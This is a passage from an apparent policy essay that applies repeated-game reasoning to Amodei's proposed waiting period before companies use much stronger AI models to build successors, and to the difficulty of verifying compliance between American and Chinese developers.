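Amodei also suggests requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using new and much stronger models to build their successors. This matters for repeated play because a company that could turn a small lead into a permanent one would have little to fear from later punishment, since its rivals might never catch up. In the contest's terms, δ would be close to zero. A waiting period gives rivals and regulators time to respond to a breach if somebody detects it.

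But an American law wouldn't cover developers in China. Amodei rejects a complete pause partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and he acknowledges that their compliance would be hard to verify. Chinese developers would have just as little reason to trust American promises they couldn't check. The evaluators he wants inside American companies could help only if the Chinese government trusted their reports.
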